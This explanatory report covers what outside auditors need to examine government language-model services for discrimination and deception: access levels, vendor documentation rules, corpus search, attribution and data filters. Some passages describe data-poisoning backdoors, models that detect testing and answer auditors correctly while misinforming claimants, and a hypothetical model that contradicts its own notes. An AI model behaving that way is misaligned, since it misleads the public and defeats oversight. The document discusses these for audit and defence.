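# Auditing large language models in public services: the access to data, training, evaluations and deployment that outside auditors need

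## How language models are built and used in public services, and what an audit asks

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Governments mostly rent these models from private companies, and use them to answer citizens' questions, summarise files and help officials reach decisions. An audit of such a system is a structured examination against stated criteria by someone independent of those who built or run it. The audits considered here examine whether the system discriminates against people and whether it deceives them.

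Nobody wrote a language model's behaviour down as rules, so an auditor cannot settle either matter by reading the program, as they could with an older benefits calculator. The behaviour results from a series of choices by several organisations, and most of those choices leave no visible trace in the answer a citizen sees. This is why auditability matters, meaning the degree to which the records, access and resources needed for a reliable audit exist and can be obtained. Auditability is separate from fairness, and a perfectly fair model can still be very hard to audit.

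### From collected text to an official's decision

The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model, starts by collecting text from web pages, books, computer code and licensed archives. It then filters this text to select what enters the training corpus. A filter may be a simple rule, such as dropping any page that contains a word on a list, or a classifier that scores each page for quality. A word list meant to exclude pornography can also remove health advice for gay men, leaving the model with less of that advice to learn from.

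In the first training the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, take their shape from the corpus. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and asks the model, at each position, for the probability of every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the token that really came next. The less probable the model had rated it, the larger the penalty. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or fairness. If nurses in the corpus are mostly "she", predicting "she" lowers the loss.

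In the next stage, post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores the outputs and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward model is usually trained on comparisons of pairs of answers, made by people or other models. If those comparisons tend to favour confident answers over hesitant ones, the training reinforces confidence.

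All of this normally happens before a public body signs a contract. The deployer (the public body that uses the model in a service) or a vendor between it and the developer then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Many services also retrieve documents at run time. Software searches a collection for passages similar to the question and adds them to the model's input, so the answer depends on the collection's contents and the quality of the search as well as on the model's weights.

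The last part of the system is the official who acts on the output, if there is one. The British defence ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information, according to a freedom of information request reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). This safeguard works only if staff have the time and material to check the information, and an auditor who examines only the model cannot find out whether they do.

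### What public bodies run, and who supplies it

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for citizens, includes most of this chain. DSIT, the science and technology department, describes how it works in the government's transparency register. A database holds a subset of GOV.UK's content in a numerical form that allows search by meaning, excluding the types of document likely to contain personal data. Software on GOV.UK's own cloud infrastructure handles the exchange with the user. A model from the American company Anthropic, hosted in a GOV.UK account on Amazon's cloud, generates the text.

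GOV.UK Chat now uses Anthropic's technology, but it first ran on OpenAI's, according to PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026). *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), an account from the government's own blog, dates the prototype to July 2023. The product kept its name, but the change of supplier replaced the corpus, the filters, the first training and the post-training all at once, so test results from the OpenAI period are weak evidence about the present service.

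The GOV.UK app had 563,000 registered users when the government opened its chatbot to them, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. The chatbot is opt-in, so this figure is not a count of its users. The same article reports the Government Digital Service's claim that the chatbot was 90% accurate in tests. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the team counted 508 attempts to trick the system into inappropriate answers during two pilots, and that the guardrails stopped every one. Both figures come from the people who run the service, and the second can only include attempts that somebody noticed. The official help page, *About GOV.UK Chat*, warns users that AI tools can "confidently provide false information" and tells them to check the linked pages.

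Case summaries carry higher stakes. The Home Office has piloted one tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews for caseworkers and another that searches the department's country information and summarises the results. The department published its own evaluation of both in 2025. A caseworker who relies on a summary bases the decision on what the model kept, and an omission is harder to spot than a false sentence.

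Assist is a writing tool for government communications staff, and its register entry is unusually clear about who holds what. The Cabinet Office states there that the tool calls a model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, and that Anthropic, which trained the model, never receives Assist's data. This is good for privacy, but it means an auditor cannot get the conversations from Anthropic or the training corpus from the Cabinet Office. Departments can also host models themselves, as Lambert (2025), a data scientist at the trade department, discusses in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*. A department that holds a model's weights can let an auditor examine them, but one that rents a proprietary model by the query generally cannot, even when the model runs inside the department's own cloud account.

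Nobody knows precisely how widely public services use language models. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) found that 37% of the British public bodies that responded to its survey had deployed AI, in 74 use cases. The figure is old for this field and does not separate language models from other AI.

The register should be a better source, but a missing entry may mean that no tool exists, that the tool is out of scope, or that the department has not yet recorded it. The register uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format in which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools. All departments and arm's-length bodies have had to comply with the standard since February 2024, according to a minister's answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). But the standard covers only tools that significantly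 influence decisions or interact with the public, and its phased rollout is continuing, as the same minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

The register is also an unreliable way to find out which models the state depends on. In November 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked departments separately whether they used any open-weight model (one whose weights are public) from a developer based in China. The work and pensions department replied that it does not (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). The Foreign Office replied only that it does not make such models available to staff on its cloud platforms (UK Parliament, *China*, 2026). That leaves open whether a supplier has built one into a product that the department buys. Neither reply names a model that the department does use.

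### What an auditor can reach

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the starting point for much of the later debate, sorts the possible kinds of access and lists the techniques that each level permits. In the paper's vocabulary, an attack is a search for inputs that make the model misbehave. A gradient is a calculation of how the output would change if a weight or an input changed slightly, and an attacker can use it to choose which way to search. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a model's internal activity how it arrives at an output.

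| Access | What the auditor has | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test sets; hand-written attacks; attacks carried over from another model; automated search that needs no gradients |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | The above, plus attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, but no copy of the weights | The above, plus gradient-based attacks, attacks on internal activations, interpretability work and fine-tuning |
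| White-box | The weights and activations themselves | The above, plus copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documentation, internal test results, deployment details | Review of methods, data and source code; tests aimed at weaknesses that the records reveal |

The first four rows are ordered by level of access, but outside-the-box access does not fit in that order. An auditor who had the training records but could not query the model would be unable to test it, while one who had the complete weights might still not know what text the developer had filtered out. Outside-the-box access also varies greatly in depth, from a model card, which is a short published summary of a model, to the full documentation of training and testing.

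Casper and colleagues give several reasons to distrust an audit that relies only on queries. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thought of. The auditor also cannot separate the model from the filters around it. If GOV.UK Chat declines a question, the refusal might come from the weights, the system prompt or a guardrail, and each would need a different fix. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for non-discrimination while its reasoning remains biased.

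Google, however, argued while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021 that there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, since an auditor can learn little about what a language model will write from the code that runs it. But that is not a reason to deny auditors access to weights, data or internal test results. The section "Testing for deception and what access to a model's internals adds" covers measurements of how much deeper access adds.

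Deployers could provide some of the access that auditors lack. A department that runs a public chatbot normally controls its system prompt, document collection and logs, and could show them to an auditor without asking its supplier to open the model's weights.

### Who does the auditing

Supreme audit institutions, such as Britain's National Audit Office, examine public bodies on behalf of parliaments. They know how to follow a decision through a bureaucracy, but they have traditionally examined the bodies that deploy models rather than the companies that train them. Data protection and equality regulators can investigate particular complaints or whole sectors. The section "Legal powers to inspect and ways to protect secrets" covers what these institutions and regulators can compel a private developer to hand over.

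Contracted assessors work for a fee, often paid by the organisation they are examining, which somewhat weakens their claim to be independent. The British government is trying to expand this trade, and in June 2026 it launched a stakeholder consortium on AI assurance with BCS, the professional body for computing (*UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, Computer Weekly, 2026). Academic and civil-society researchers have more freedom but usually less access, often no more than an ordinary customer account. Claimants who take a public body to court also hire experts, who typically start work after the harm has happened and have to explain one person's case using whatever documents the other side has disclosed.

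### Discrimination and deception in one invented case

As a made-up example, suppose a benefits agency runs a chatbot on a rented model. The agency's rules let it backdate a payment by up to three months for people who claim late.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. If the chatbot explains backdating to Emily Clarke but not to Fatima Hussain, who asks the same question in the same words, and the perceived ethnicity of the name accounts for the difference, the agency has directly discriminated, even if nobody intended it. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule or practice applies to everyone but puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the body cannot justify it as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. For example, if the chatbot closes any session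 after five minutes without typing, people who use a screen reader or type with difficulty may lose their sessions far more often. Swapping names in test questions would not reveal this, so the auditor needs records of how sessions end for different groups. The auditor also needs the agency's reasons for the limit, because the legal answer depends partly on whether a less harmful setting would have achieved the same aim.

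People use "deception" more loosely, for four different things. A claimant might ask about backdating and read that none is possible. If the model is accurately repeating an outdated page in the agency's database, this is an honest error. The claimant still loses three months' money, but the agency can fix the error by replacing the page.

Now suppose that the database is correct and the model's working notes state the three-month rule, but the reply still denies it, perhaps because post-training rewarded replies that end conversations quickly. For an audit, this counts as a lie, meaning an output that contradicts what the model otherwise represents as true and tends to mislead. The model does not need human-like intentions, but calling the reply a lie requires evidence of what the model represents as true. The reply alone does not provide that evidence, so a claimant who sees only the reply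 cannot tell whether it is a lie or an error.

A developer can mislead the public about a model even if the model never gives a false reply. For example, a company might advertise 98% accuracy on benefits questions without disclosing that its test set contained no questions about late claims. To catch this, an auditor needs the test questions and the scoring rules, and would learn little from chatting with the model.

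Manipulation of the audit is the most awkward of the four because it corrupts the evidence on the other three. The vendor might learn the auditor's questions in advance and train the model on those alone, or route the auditor's account to a better model than the public gets. Casper and colleagues similarly note that developers who know the tests can fix the output on test cases and leave the flaw in place. Even without human manipulation, a model may detect cues that it is being tested, a capacity known as evaluation awareness, and answer the auditor's question about backdating correctly while it continues to misinform claimants.

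## What developers' documents disclose

The easiest evidence for an auditor to get is the developer's own documentation. Much of it takes the form of model cards, system cards and data cards. System cards also cover the safeguards and tools around the model, and data cards describe a training dataset. From a good card, a benefits agency could learn where the training text came from, what the model does badly and how it scored in tests. But developers largely decide what goes into these documents.

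Developers' documents often disclose little. Hickok (2026) reports in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a 2025 model, describes the training data as "diverse datasets" from the public internet, from partners, and from users, trainers and researchers. That description would fit almost any large model. Hickok adds that xAI released Grok 4 with no system card, and that its card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

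### What American agencies must request

A government can demand better documents as a condition of buying. American federal agencies have had to request some since 11 December 2025, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memorandum covers any language model that an agency buys, except for national security systems. Agencies need to add its terms to existing contracts only where practicable.

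Every new solicitation must request four things: an acceptable use policy, which sets out the uses the developer considers appropriate; "model, system, and/or data cards"; end-user resources, meaning tutorials and developer guides; and a way for users to report outputs that violate the memorandum's principles, which can be a general inbox. The budget office remarks that vendors rarely produce all three types of card. Only the cards are likely to contain anything about training or test results.

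An agency may request more if its planned use calls for it, and the budget office suggests that models facing the public might. It groups these enhanced requests under four headings:

- Pre-training and post-training activities. These include steps that affect factual accuracy, system prompts, the types of output that filters block, red teaming for bias (deliberate attempts to provoke biased answers), any training done outside the United States, and changes made to satisfy other governments' rules.
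- Model evaluations, meaning the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, plus benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy. Some cases call for comparisons across languages.
- Enterprise-level controls, such as instructions that the customer can add, tools for comparing models, and features that make the model cite its sources.
- Third-party modifications, meaning any system prompt, filter or fine-tuning added by a vendor that did not develop the model. An auditor needs this to work out which organisation in the chain caused a fault.

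Under these headings, an agency can get descriptions of how the developer trained, tested and configured the model, but not the training data itself. A vendor could describe the training in a few paragraphs without giving the agency a way to check whether a particular website was in the corpus. The budget office also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights.

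Models that an agency acquires under a free, open-source licence are exempt from the requirements, although agencies should set up their own checks before using them. The exemption makes some sense, because there may be no vendor to ask. But public weights often come without a description of the training data, so an agency could have less documentation for such a model than for a proprietary one. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office's director decides otherwise.

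### Neutrality is not equal treatment

The documents are supposed to show compliance with two principles from a July 2025 executive order. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers do not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

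Neither principle is a test for unlawful discrimination. The invented benefits chatbot that explains backdating to Emily Clarke but not to Fatima Hussain expresses no partisan view, and if it just omits the rule for Hussain, it may not say anything false. A chatbot that lectures every claimant on tax policy is partisan but treats them all alike. The budget office's example of a bias test is a pair of prompts on political topics. The same method would work with prompts that differ in a person's name or disability, but an agency would have to think to ask for that.

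The two aims may even conflict somewhat. The executive order includes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the agendas to be kept out of government models, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes. A developer that had fine-tuned a model to reduce racial stereotypes might therefore prefer to describe that work vaguely.

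The truth-seeking principle is closer to what an audit for deception examines, but it applies only to the output. A chatbot that repeats an outdated page and one that contradicts its own working notes would both violate the principle, and an agency could not use it to tell them apart.

### Vendors assess themselves

Hickok, whose organisation has lobbied for stricter procurement rules, mainly objects that agencies rely on vendors' own evaluations. The vendor supplies the benchmark scores and also receives users' complaints. An earlier memorandum, from April 2025, calls for independent evaluation of the AI that agencies buy, but M-26-04 does not repeat this. The gap may be narrower than it looks, since the budget office presents M-26-04 as a complement to the earlier memorandum. It is probably more damaging that nobody has set a minimum level of detail for the cards, so an agency may be unable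 to compare two vendors even if both comply.

Modest requests have a decent case, though, because agencies often buy models through resellers or inside larger software products. These sellers can't hand over training records they never received, and the Office of Management and Budget notes that what they can provide depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. If agencies insisted on more, they would probably get boilerplate or no bids. Crowell & Moring observe that many developers already publish some of the required information, so compliance should be fairly easy. But for the same reason, the minimum requests may give an auditor little that isn't already online.

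### The European summary of training content

European law requires more disclosure about training data. Since 2 August 2025, any company that places a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including an open-source one, has had to publish a summary of the content used to train it. For models already on the market by then, companies have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes the form they must fill in.

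The form opens with general information: the provider, the model version, any model it derives from, the latest date of the data, and the languages covered. For the amount of text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion (a ten-thousand-fold range), or more than 10 trillion. The main part of the form covers the data sources, and the detail required varies a lot by type of source.

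| Source of data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one (over 3% of all the public data of its type); a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
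| Pages the developer crawled | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content (for smaller companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer) |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used it, and a general description of the services it came from |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, or information about them if they are not on the market |
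| Anything else | A description in prose |

The final part covers how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The Commission left out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets. An auditor could therefore learn that a forum was among the top domains, but not whether it supplied a thousandth of the text or a tenth. The mandatory fields also don't cover documents that a service retrieves at run time, such as those in the database that GOV.UK Chat uses to answer questions.

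The most serious omission for discrimination is data filtering. The Commission asks for a general description of measures against illegal content but expressly excludes "data selection practices", and the size figures refer to the data left after processing. If a developer used a word list to filter out lawful pornography and the list also removed health advice for gay men, the developer would not have to mention the list or that the advice was removed.

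The European Commission gives non-discrimination as one reason for publishing summaries of training data. It hopes that companies building on a model can judge how diverse the data is and compensate for gaps. The description of crawled pages should include their geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics. Given the Commission's aim, it is a little odd that developers have to give demographic details for the training data as a whole only where these are readily available, relevant and practicable to provide. A developer that never measured them therefore has nothing to report.

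In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries of training content and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The EU's AI Office could not enforce the requirement to publish these summaries until August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

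The researchers found four labelled summaries, all from smaller or non-commercial developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They graded all five on up to 242 points. Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss national initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document, which is not presented as the legal summary, got 33% and 25%. Its answer to a question about whether public data went into the training was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

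These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much an auditor learns from it. The company Bria scored 87% and 95%, but its model was trained only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little information.

### How much companies disclose

The broadest measure of disclosure is an annual index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition found, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. Seven companies submitted reports on their practices, and the team compiled reports for the other six from public material, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 89%. The companies could then respond, which raised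 scores by almost ten points on average.

The 13 companies' mean score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Data was among the weakest areas. Companies averaged 31% of the available points for disclosing how they acquired their data and 15% for disclosing its properties (size, languages, subject areas, outside access, and whether anyone could replicate it). Eight companies scored zero on properties. Anthropic, which supplies the model behind GOV.UK Chat, scored 25% on acquisition and zero on properties for Claude 4, its flagship at the time.

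IBM got full marks on both, which shows that a commercial developer can disclose this information, though IBM sells mainly to businesses and may have more to gain from doing so. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released their models' weights but disclosed little about their data. Each scored 20% on data properties because the only item it disclosed in that group was the size of the data.

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in the first edition, in 2023, to 58 in 2024. It has fallen since, but the 2025 score is not directly comparable because 55 of that edition's indicators are new and the team made others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report is a better sign of declining cooperation. It fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the team's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*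 (2025).

Public registers of algorithms describe how systems are deployed, which developers' documents mostly leave out. Britain's register explains what GOV.UK Chat searches and who hosts it. In the United States, agencies list their uses of AI in inventories. These held 2,133 entries at the start of 2025, but the Trump administration soon took them off the government's AI website, Hickok reports, and in March 2026 the consolidated list was still incomplete. For language models, the public could see little beyond the names. An auditor can use a register to find out whom to ask, but is unlikely to find test results in it.

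### Whether documents could reveal unequal treatment

An auditor who had all of these documents for the benefits chatbot but could not query it could discover that it treats Clarke and Hussain differently if somebody had already measured and published the difference. A vendor's bias test that swapped names and reported the results by group might show this difference. Benchmark scores by language might show that the model answers less accurately in Polish than in English, which would be a reason to look for indirect discrimination.

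But such results are scarce. Wan and colleagues found that only four of the 13 companies they studied both evaluated risks before release and reported the results on release, and only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. A developer's test also normally leaves out the agency's system prompt and document collection, either of which could create or remove a difference between groups. The developer also chose which groups to compare and how large a difference to tolerate. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers should have to disclose choices of this kind, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Nothing currently requires them to do so. The section "Checking the developer's own evaluations" discusses how far to trust the reported scores.

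Documents can also reveal instructions that treat people unequally. If the system prompt told the chatbot to refer anyone with a foreign-sounding name to a telephone line, an auditor could find this just by reading the prompt. A user guide might mention the five-minute time-out, but it would not show how many people with screen readers lose their sessions.

Summaries of training content support only weaker inferences. If a summary lists very few disability organisations among its domains, auditors have a reason to test questions about disability benefits. The list is not evidence that the answers are worse, because post-training or the agency's own documents may have supplied the missing information.

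An auditor also has to be careful in interpreting what a model card omits. If a card does not mention ethnicity, the developer may have tested for differences between ethnic groups and found none, found some and left them out, or never tested. A specific claim is much more useful. If the vendor states that accuracy is the same for all ethnic groups, an auditor who can query the model can try to disprove it.

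## Inspecting the training corpus and its filters

An auditor with access to the training corpus can check the developer's description against the text. Commercial developers mostly keep their corpora secret, so research on inspecting training corpora relies on public collections, such as the free web archive Common Crawl, or on models the researchers trained themselves.

### Counting documents and describing groups

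The easiest task is to have software sort the documents by website, language and date and count the tokens in each group. An auditor would then know the exact mix of sources, which the European summary leaves out.

Counting mentions of a social group is harder, because web pages carry no labels for the people they describe. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) matched names in the text to Wikidata, a public database that records people's gender and birthplace. This works only for people well known enough to have an entry. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) also searched for nationalities and gender terms, which finds people without an entry, but only where the text states their nationality or gender. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied the people who publish the text. It collected the "about" pages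 of 10.3 million websites and linked 63% of the sites to a country. It did not try to infer race or gender, since few such pages state either.

To measure how a corpus describes a group, an auditor can compare the words in sentences that mention the group with the words in all sentences. A common score is pointwise mutual information,

PMI(w, g) = log₂ [ p(w | g) / p(w) ],

where p(w) is the share of all sentences that contain the word w, and p(w | g) is its share among sentences that mention group g. Suppose "fraud" appears in 0.2% of all sentences and in 0.6% of those that mention refugees. The ratio is 3 and the score is about 1.6. A score of zero would mean no association. The score doesn't distinguish an accusation from a rebuttal, though. A newspaper series that debunked stories about refugee fraud would raise it, so somebody still has to read a sample of the sentences.

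### How many documents an auditor has to read

For common features, a random sample is enough. Suppose about 1% of the documents mention disability benefits, and the auditor wants to estimate that share to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of documents needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² ≈ 38,000,

where p is the share and d the margin of error. This number hardly changes with the size of the corpus, so 38,000 documents would do for a million or for ten billion.

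Rare content is harder to find by random sampling. Suppose 250 of a billion documents are harmful. The chance that n random draws miss all of them is (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)ⁿ. This falls to 0.05, giving a 95% chance of finding at least one, after about 12 million draws. At a minute per document, one person would need more than a century of working years to read them.

The figure of 250 comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change how the model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and planted a fixed number of documents in each corpus. With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.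 Planting 100 documents was not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

The planted behaviour was a backdoor, meaning it appeared only when the input contained a particular trigger. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor, which gives an auditor a reason to inspect the data. But Souly and colleagues mainly tested backdoors that made a model produce gibberish. They did not test whether so few documents could make a model lie to claimants or treat ethnic groups differently, which might take more documents.

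### Searching the full text

An auditor who knows which phrase to look for can use a full-text index to find every copy instead of sampling. Such an index is usually built on a suffix array. A suffix is the text from some position to the end, so a corpus has as many suffixes as characters. The software sorts the suffixes alphabetically and stores their positions. All the suffixes that begin with "no backdating" are then in one block of the sorted list. The software finds the start and end of the block by repeatedly halving the range it searches, and the size of the block is the number of occurrences.

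A suffix array takes up several times as much storage as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed alternative called an FM-index, which geneticists already used to search DNA. It stores only some of the positions, plus the character that precedes each suffix in the text, listed in the suffixes' sorted order. The software reads the query backwards. To count "na" in "banana", it takes the three suffixes that begin with "a" ("a", "ana" and "anana") and checks the character before each one. These are "n", "n" and "b", so "na" occurs twice. For a longer query, the software repeats this step for each further character.

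The resulting index was 44% of the size of the text. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine, and could count how often a short phrase appeared in under half a second and a long passage in 25 seconds at most. A developer with the budget to train a large model could afford this. Auditors can also use the index to check whether a test's questions were in the training data, which matters when judging the developer's scores on that test.

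The index's main weakness is that it finds only exact matches. A search for "no backdating" misses "you can't claim for earlier months", as well as misspellings and translations. It also can't find a poisoned document unless the auditor can guess some of its wording. A classifier that reads every document could find passages that nobody thought to search for, but its false alarms would far outnumber the real cases. If it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, a billion documents would produce a million false alarms, compared with the 250 real cases.

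### Tracing an answer to training text

An auditor may also want to start from a bad answer and work back to its source. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, does this for the institute's own OLMo models, whose training data is public. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest runs of words in the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
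2. Keep the most distinctive runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. The software multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run and prefers the lowest products, which favours long runs of uncommon words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. Merge runs that overlap and extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by the distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

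For one of the models, this means searching 3.2 billion documents, and a trace takes about 4.5 seconds on average. Any developer that holds its own training data could offer auditors the same service, perhaps without handing over the corpus.

If the hypothetical benefits chatbot tells a claimant that no backdating is possible, a trace might lead to an old forum post containing the same sentence. The match would be a useful lead, but Liu and colleagues caution against treating it as the cause of the output. The model may have learned the claim from many paraphrases that the trace can't find, or the sentence may just be common.

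Attribution methods try to estimate the cause. The best-known kind, the influence function, asks how the model's loss on an answer would change if one training document had been missing. Retraining the model once per document would settle this, but nobody can afford it, so the software approximates. It calculates the gradient of the loss on the answer, which shows how each weight would have to move to make the answer more likely. It does the same for each training document, then compares the two:

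influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where z is the document, q the answer and L the loss. H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves as the weights change, and it corrects for some weights being much more sensitive than others. A high score means that training on the document pushed the weights in a direction that favours the answer. H is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so the methods differ mainly in how they approximate it. All of them need the weights as well as the corpus.

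In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) ran an attribution method over a whole corpus of 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. A much older technique, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, was better at finding text that states a given fact. The attribution method was better at finding text that made the model more likely to give the answer when it trained on that text again. Many of those influential documents did not state the fact, and only gave the model more exposure to a name or a type of answer. An auditor who uses an attribution method to look for the source of an answer may therefore get many documents that mention the same town, for example, but do not state the fact.

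Later tests have given mixed results. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, found that they beat word matching, and explained the opposite result in earlier tests by overlap in wording between questions and documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts so that they knew exactly which documents were responsible. TRAK, a leading method, recovered about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but under 10% when 50 did. Real corpora repeat most claims many times, so the second figure is probably the better guide. The team traced much of the problem to averaging over long documents, which dilutes the few words that carry a fact. Scoring only the most relevant words and changing the loss raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

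That is a large improvement, but it was measured on artificial facts. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data. The methods also disagree with one another, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports their claim. An auditor should at least choose the method before seeing the results, and should not accept a single attribution score from a developer as proof of where a behaviour came from.

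### What filters do

Everything so far concerns text that the developer kept. Before training, the developer also discards a great deal, usually with several kinds of filter in sequence:

- A blocklist rejects text that contains a listed word, or that comes from a listed website. It ignores context.
- A toxicity classifier scores text for abuse or hatred, and the developer discards whatever scores above a threshold.
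- A quality classifier scores how closely a page resembles a reference collection that the developer considers good, often Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users linked to. Subjects and styles that are rare in the reference collection score badly.
- Language identification estimates how likely a page is to be in the wanted language. It is less reliable for dialects and for pages that mix languages.
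- Deduplication removes repeated text. It could cost a group some of its presence if the group's information circulates mainly as copies of the same leaflet, though the studies described here did not measure this.

The order of the filters also matters, since a page that fails one step never reaches the next. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, warns that applying language identification, deduplication and a quality classifier in sequence tends to remove minority dialects and languages with little text online.

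Developers disclose little about how they filter training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers do not release the scripts needed to repeat their filtering. Google's report on its Gemma model, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" without naming the word lists or thresholds. Sometimes even the developer can't fully inspect the filter. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), developers have often used closed commercial classifiers to remove toxic text.

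### Whose text the filters remove

The early evidence came from C4, a web corpus that Google researchers had filtered with a blocklist of sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues examined C4 in 2021 and, according to Stranisci and colleagues, documented that such lists suppress harmless text by and about gay and transgender people and sex educators. Dodge and colleagues could do this because C4 exists in both filtered and unfiltered versions.

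Stranisci and Hardmeier later ran seven filters over the same samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The table covers five of these filters. "Post-colonial" is the paper's term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
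|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of sexual terms | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Blocklist of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit links as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise that the filters aimed at harmful text remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Their figures support this, but the quality classifiers remove far more text, and they remove mentions of men more often. If a developer used both the blocklist of sexual terms and the Wikipedia classifier, and the two acted independently, about 83% of the mentions of Western men and about 84% of those of Western women would remain. An auditor who tested only the blocklist would wrongly conclude that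 the combined filtering lowered women's share of these mentions.

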